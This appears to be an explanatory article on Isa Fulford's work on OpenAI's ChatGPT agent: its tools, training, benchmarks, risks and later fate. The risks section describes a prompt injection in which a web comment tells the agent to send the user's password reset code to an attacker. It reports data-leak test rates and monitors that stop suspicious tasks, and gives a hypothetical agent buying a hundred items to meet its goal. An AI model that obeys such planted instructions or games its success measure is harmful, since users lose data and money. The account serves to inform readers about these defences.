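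Fulford's contribution is harder to identify than it was for Deep Research, because OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) lists only the company as its author. In the Sequoia interview, she said that researchers, product staff and designers started with the tasks they wanted the agent to do, then worked backwards to the training. She credited the slide-making feature to colleagues she called Aiden, Paloma and Martin, among others, and said Jon Blackman had pushed the work on spreadsheets and data science. Her account is consistent with her being one of several leaders on the project.

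The teams had been working together for only a few months. Fulford said the teams had internally called the training run the "minimum shippable de-risk", roughly the smallest version worth releasing that would show whether the combination worked.

### Booking a restaurant

ChatGPT agent had its own virtual computer, a simulated machine running on OpenAI's servers. The model could use several tools on it:

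- The text browser retrieved the words on a page, which made it fast for searching and reading.
- The visual browser displayed the page as a person would see it, and let the model click, type and drag.
- The terminal ran code and could create files such as spreadsheets and slides.
- Connections to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub let the model look up the user's own information.

Sun used the example of finding a restaurant and booking a table. Suppose a user wants an Italian dinner for six on Friday at no more than £40 a head. The agent can check the user's calendar through a connected service and find that the user is free from seven. It then uses the text browser to read reviews and narrows the choice to two restaurants.

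Both publish their set menus as files, so the agent downloads them and runs a short program in the terminal to compare the prices. With a 12.5% service charge, the £32 menu comes to £36 a head and the £38 menu to £42.75, so only the first is within budget.

Next, the agent opens that restaurant's page in the visual browser, which Sun explained lets it look at photographs of the food and see which tables are free. Booking pages usually load available times with JavaScript, code that runs inside the browser, so the text browser may not show them. The agent finds a table at 7.30 and fills in the form. If the site requires an account, the user can take control of the browser and log in. The agent should ask permission before completing the booking.

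The model can make these switches because its tools have what Fulford called shared state. A file downloaded in the browser is available in the terminal, just as applications on a laptop can open the same file. The model can also start reading a page in the text browser and reopen it in the visual one. Without shared state, the user or a separate program would have to move the menus and the restaurant's address from one tool to the next.

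The agent still had difficulty with some simple steps. Fulford said that "for some reason" picking a date from a calendar menu was the hardest task, a problem for an agent meant to make bookings.

The user could also interrupt. Fulford compared working with the agent to messaging a colleague, who might ask a question halfway through a task or be told that you only want blue trainers. This mattered because tasks were long. One colleague's request for a financial model of OpenAI, with a slide deck, took 28 minutes, and Chu had just run a task that took an hour. Sun said the model could keep going for that long because it recorded what it was doing, which let it continue past the limit on how much text it could process at once.

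### Training on thousands of computers

The team trained the agent with reinforcement learning, as OpenAI had done with o1 and Deep Research. They put all the tools on one virtual machine, gave the model hard tasks that required them, and rewarded it for finishing correctly and efficiently. They did not tell it when to use each tool. In the restaurant example, rewarding efficiency favours reading the reviews in the text browser, because scrolling through all of them in the visual browser might lead to the same table but would take far longer.

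In some tasks the model had to find an obscure fact, and in others it had to write a long article. Sun said the team could reliably improve the model on any task whose result they could grade. Fulford added that reinforcement learning needed far less data than a model's initial training, so the model could learn something new from a small, carefully chosen set of tasks.

The method needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If all 100 attempts to use a booking form fail, there is no success to reinforce. Chu said his team had spent two or perhaps three years getting models to understand web pages well enough to complete basic tasks. The work descended from World of Bits, a 2017 OpenAI project that tried to train agents to use websites with a mouse and keyboard. Chu thought the main change since then was scale, and guessed that training had grown roughly 100,000-fold.

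Running so many computers was difficult. Chu spoke of "thousands of VMs, maybe", while Sun said the team was setting up "hundreds of thousands" of virtual machines at once. They didn't reconcile the two figures in the interview, so the true number is uncertain. The machines visited live websites, which could be down or limit the number of visits. Sun named keeping the training stable as one of the biggest challenges and said runs sometimes failed.

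### Launch results

ChatGPT agent scored 41.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, 15 points more than Deep Research had five months earlier. The score rose to 44.4% when OpenAI let the model try each question up to eight times and kept the answer for which it reported the most confidence. OpenAI again blocked some websites that might give away answers. This time it also had a second model look for signs of cheating, and counted suspicious attempts as wrong.

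On BrowseComp, the test of hard-to-find facts, the agent scored 68.9%, which was 17.4 percentage points above Deep Research. It scored 27.4% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, well ahead of o3 and o4-mini. But the agent had a browser, a terminal and a higher limit on answer length, while the older models could only run Python scripts. OpenAI also had exclusive access to 237 of the 290 private questions.

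SpreadsheetBench tests office work more directly, with 912 questions about editing spreadsheets taken from real situations. When it could edit the files directly, ChatGPT agent scored 45.5%, compared with 20.0% for Microsoft's Copilot in Excel and 71.3% for people. OpenAI graded its own model with LibreOffice on a Mac, while the original tests were run with Excel on Windows. That probably made little difference, since GPT-4o scored 16.8% in OpenAI's setup and 18.4% in the original one.

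OpenAI reported a more flattering comparison from an internal test that outsiders can't repeat. Experts compared the agent's work with that of top performers in each field, on tasks that included building loan repayment schedules and finding water wells for a hydrogen plant. They judged the agent's work to be as good or better in roughly half the cases.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent, despite having more tools, was less accurate on simple facts than a version of o3 that could also browse. On SimpleQA, a set of four thousand short factual questions, the agent got 91.4% right and o3 got 95.4%. OpenAI found that some of the agent's apparent mistakes came from flaws in the answer key, which the agent's more thorough research had exposed. The agent also scored lower on questions about people, at 94.3% to o3's 96.6%, but OpenAI didn't offer the same explanation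 for that gap.

OpenAI's later models have surpassed ChatGPT agent's scores on BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam. The newsletter writer Gopanapalli reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.2% on BrowseComp in July 2026, a year after the agent's launch.

### The risks of an agent that can act

Fulford said that Deep Research could only read, while ChatGPT agent could also change things outside the conversation, so it might complete a task and still do harm along the way. In her example, an agent asked to buy something buys a hundred different options to make sure the user is satisfied, which counts as success if the measure is whether the user got the right item.

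Prompt injection also became more dangerous. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* describes an agent that checks a user's calendar and emails while looking for somewhere to hold a group dinner. The agent comes across a malicious comment online with instructions to find a password reset code in the user's email and send it to an attacker's website. Deep Research might have come across the same comment, but an agent logged into the user's accounts can leak more of the user's information.

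OpenAI trained the model to resist such instructions, refuse certain tasks like bank transfers, and ask before taking actions with real consequences. Automated monitors, which Chu compared to antivirus software, could stop a suspicious task. On sensitive sites, the agent paused if the user stopped watching. OpenAI also turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent at launch so that an attacker couldn't extract data from it.

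The company tested the new agent against two versions of Operator, one based on GPT-4o and a later one based on o3. Higher figures are better:

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored irrelevant instructions in the visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Didn't leak data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Didn't fetch private data and then leak it | 67% | 58% | 75% |
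| Asked the user before a relevant action | 91.0% | 90.8% | 92.1% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks | 89% | 92% | 98% |

ChatGPT agent did worse than the newer Operator on four of the five tests, although it had more tools and would reach more people. The first three tests covered only the model, without its monitors and other protections. OpenAI thought the 91.0% figure understated how often the agent asked for permission, and found that it always asked before completing a financial transaction. But the model failed a third of the tests in the third row, so the agent depended heavily on those protections.

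OpenAI also treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which required extra safeguards under the company's rules. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as a precaution.

Several outside cybersecurity organisations attempted prompt injections before the launch, but OpenAI withheld the details to avoid helping attackers. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed the product's documentation and listed its compliance with existing standards as "unsure, likely same as ChatGPT". A review of documents can't confirm the figures in the table, which came from OpenAI.

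### Fulford's outlook and the end of ChatGPT agent

Fulford said that opinions differed on whether people would have one agent or a set of specialists, but that a single agent seemed easiest to use. She compared it to an excellent chief of staff who can handle any request or knows where to send it. Sun gave a technical reason for a single agent, saying that training on one kind of task, such as research, also improved the model at others, such as making slides.

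She expected memory and personalisation to become very important. She also wanted agents to start tasks without being asked, since at that point the user had to start every one. The virtual computer already supported most of what a person does on a real one, so she thought the remaining job was to train the model on as wide a range of tasks as possible.

OpenAI extended ChatGPT agent from the Pro, Plus and Team plans to Enterprise and Edu customers on August 8, 2025, according to the release notes in its *ChatGPT agent* (2025), and closed the separate Operator site. But the product struggled to keep users. About six months after the launch, The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* cited figures from the technology publication The Information that showed weekly use falling within months from a peak of four million paying subscribers, around 11% of the total, to below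 one million. Some people didn't know the agent existed, and others couldn't work out what to do with it. It also had problems with speed, reliability and security.

Fulford had told Sequoia that the team deliberately kept the product open-ended and gave it the vague name "Agent" partly to see what people would do with it. The same approach had worked for Deep Research, which people unexpectedly used for coding, but that product also had an obvious main purpose. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was turning to specialised agents, such as one for shopping, because users understood what they were for. This counts against a single general agent as a product in 2025, though not necessarily against training one general model.

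OpenAI returned to the broader idea on July 9, 2026, when *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that uses a person's apps and files and can work on a project for hours. In *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, users complained that the older agent had disappeared and that Work couldn't give them control of the browser to log in. OpenAI added support for signing in to some websites on August 25, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. The company's help page now lists ChatGPT agent as no longer available and directs users to Work, but neither that page nor the release notes from June to October 2026 give a retirement date.

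On September 29, 2026, OpenAI also began rolling out "dots", always-on agents that keep working towards a user's goal between conversations. A month later, it started letting them text unrequested updates to some users in the United States. Agents that act without being asked are close to what Fulford described in 2025, but OpenAI's announcements don't connect her with dots or ChatGPT Work.

The July 2025 Sequoia interview is the last dated source that describes her work in detail. Her undated profile on The Org lists her as a Member of Technical Staff at OpenAI who focuses on post-training research. No known talk or paper from 2026 shows what she has worked on since ChatGPT agent.
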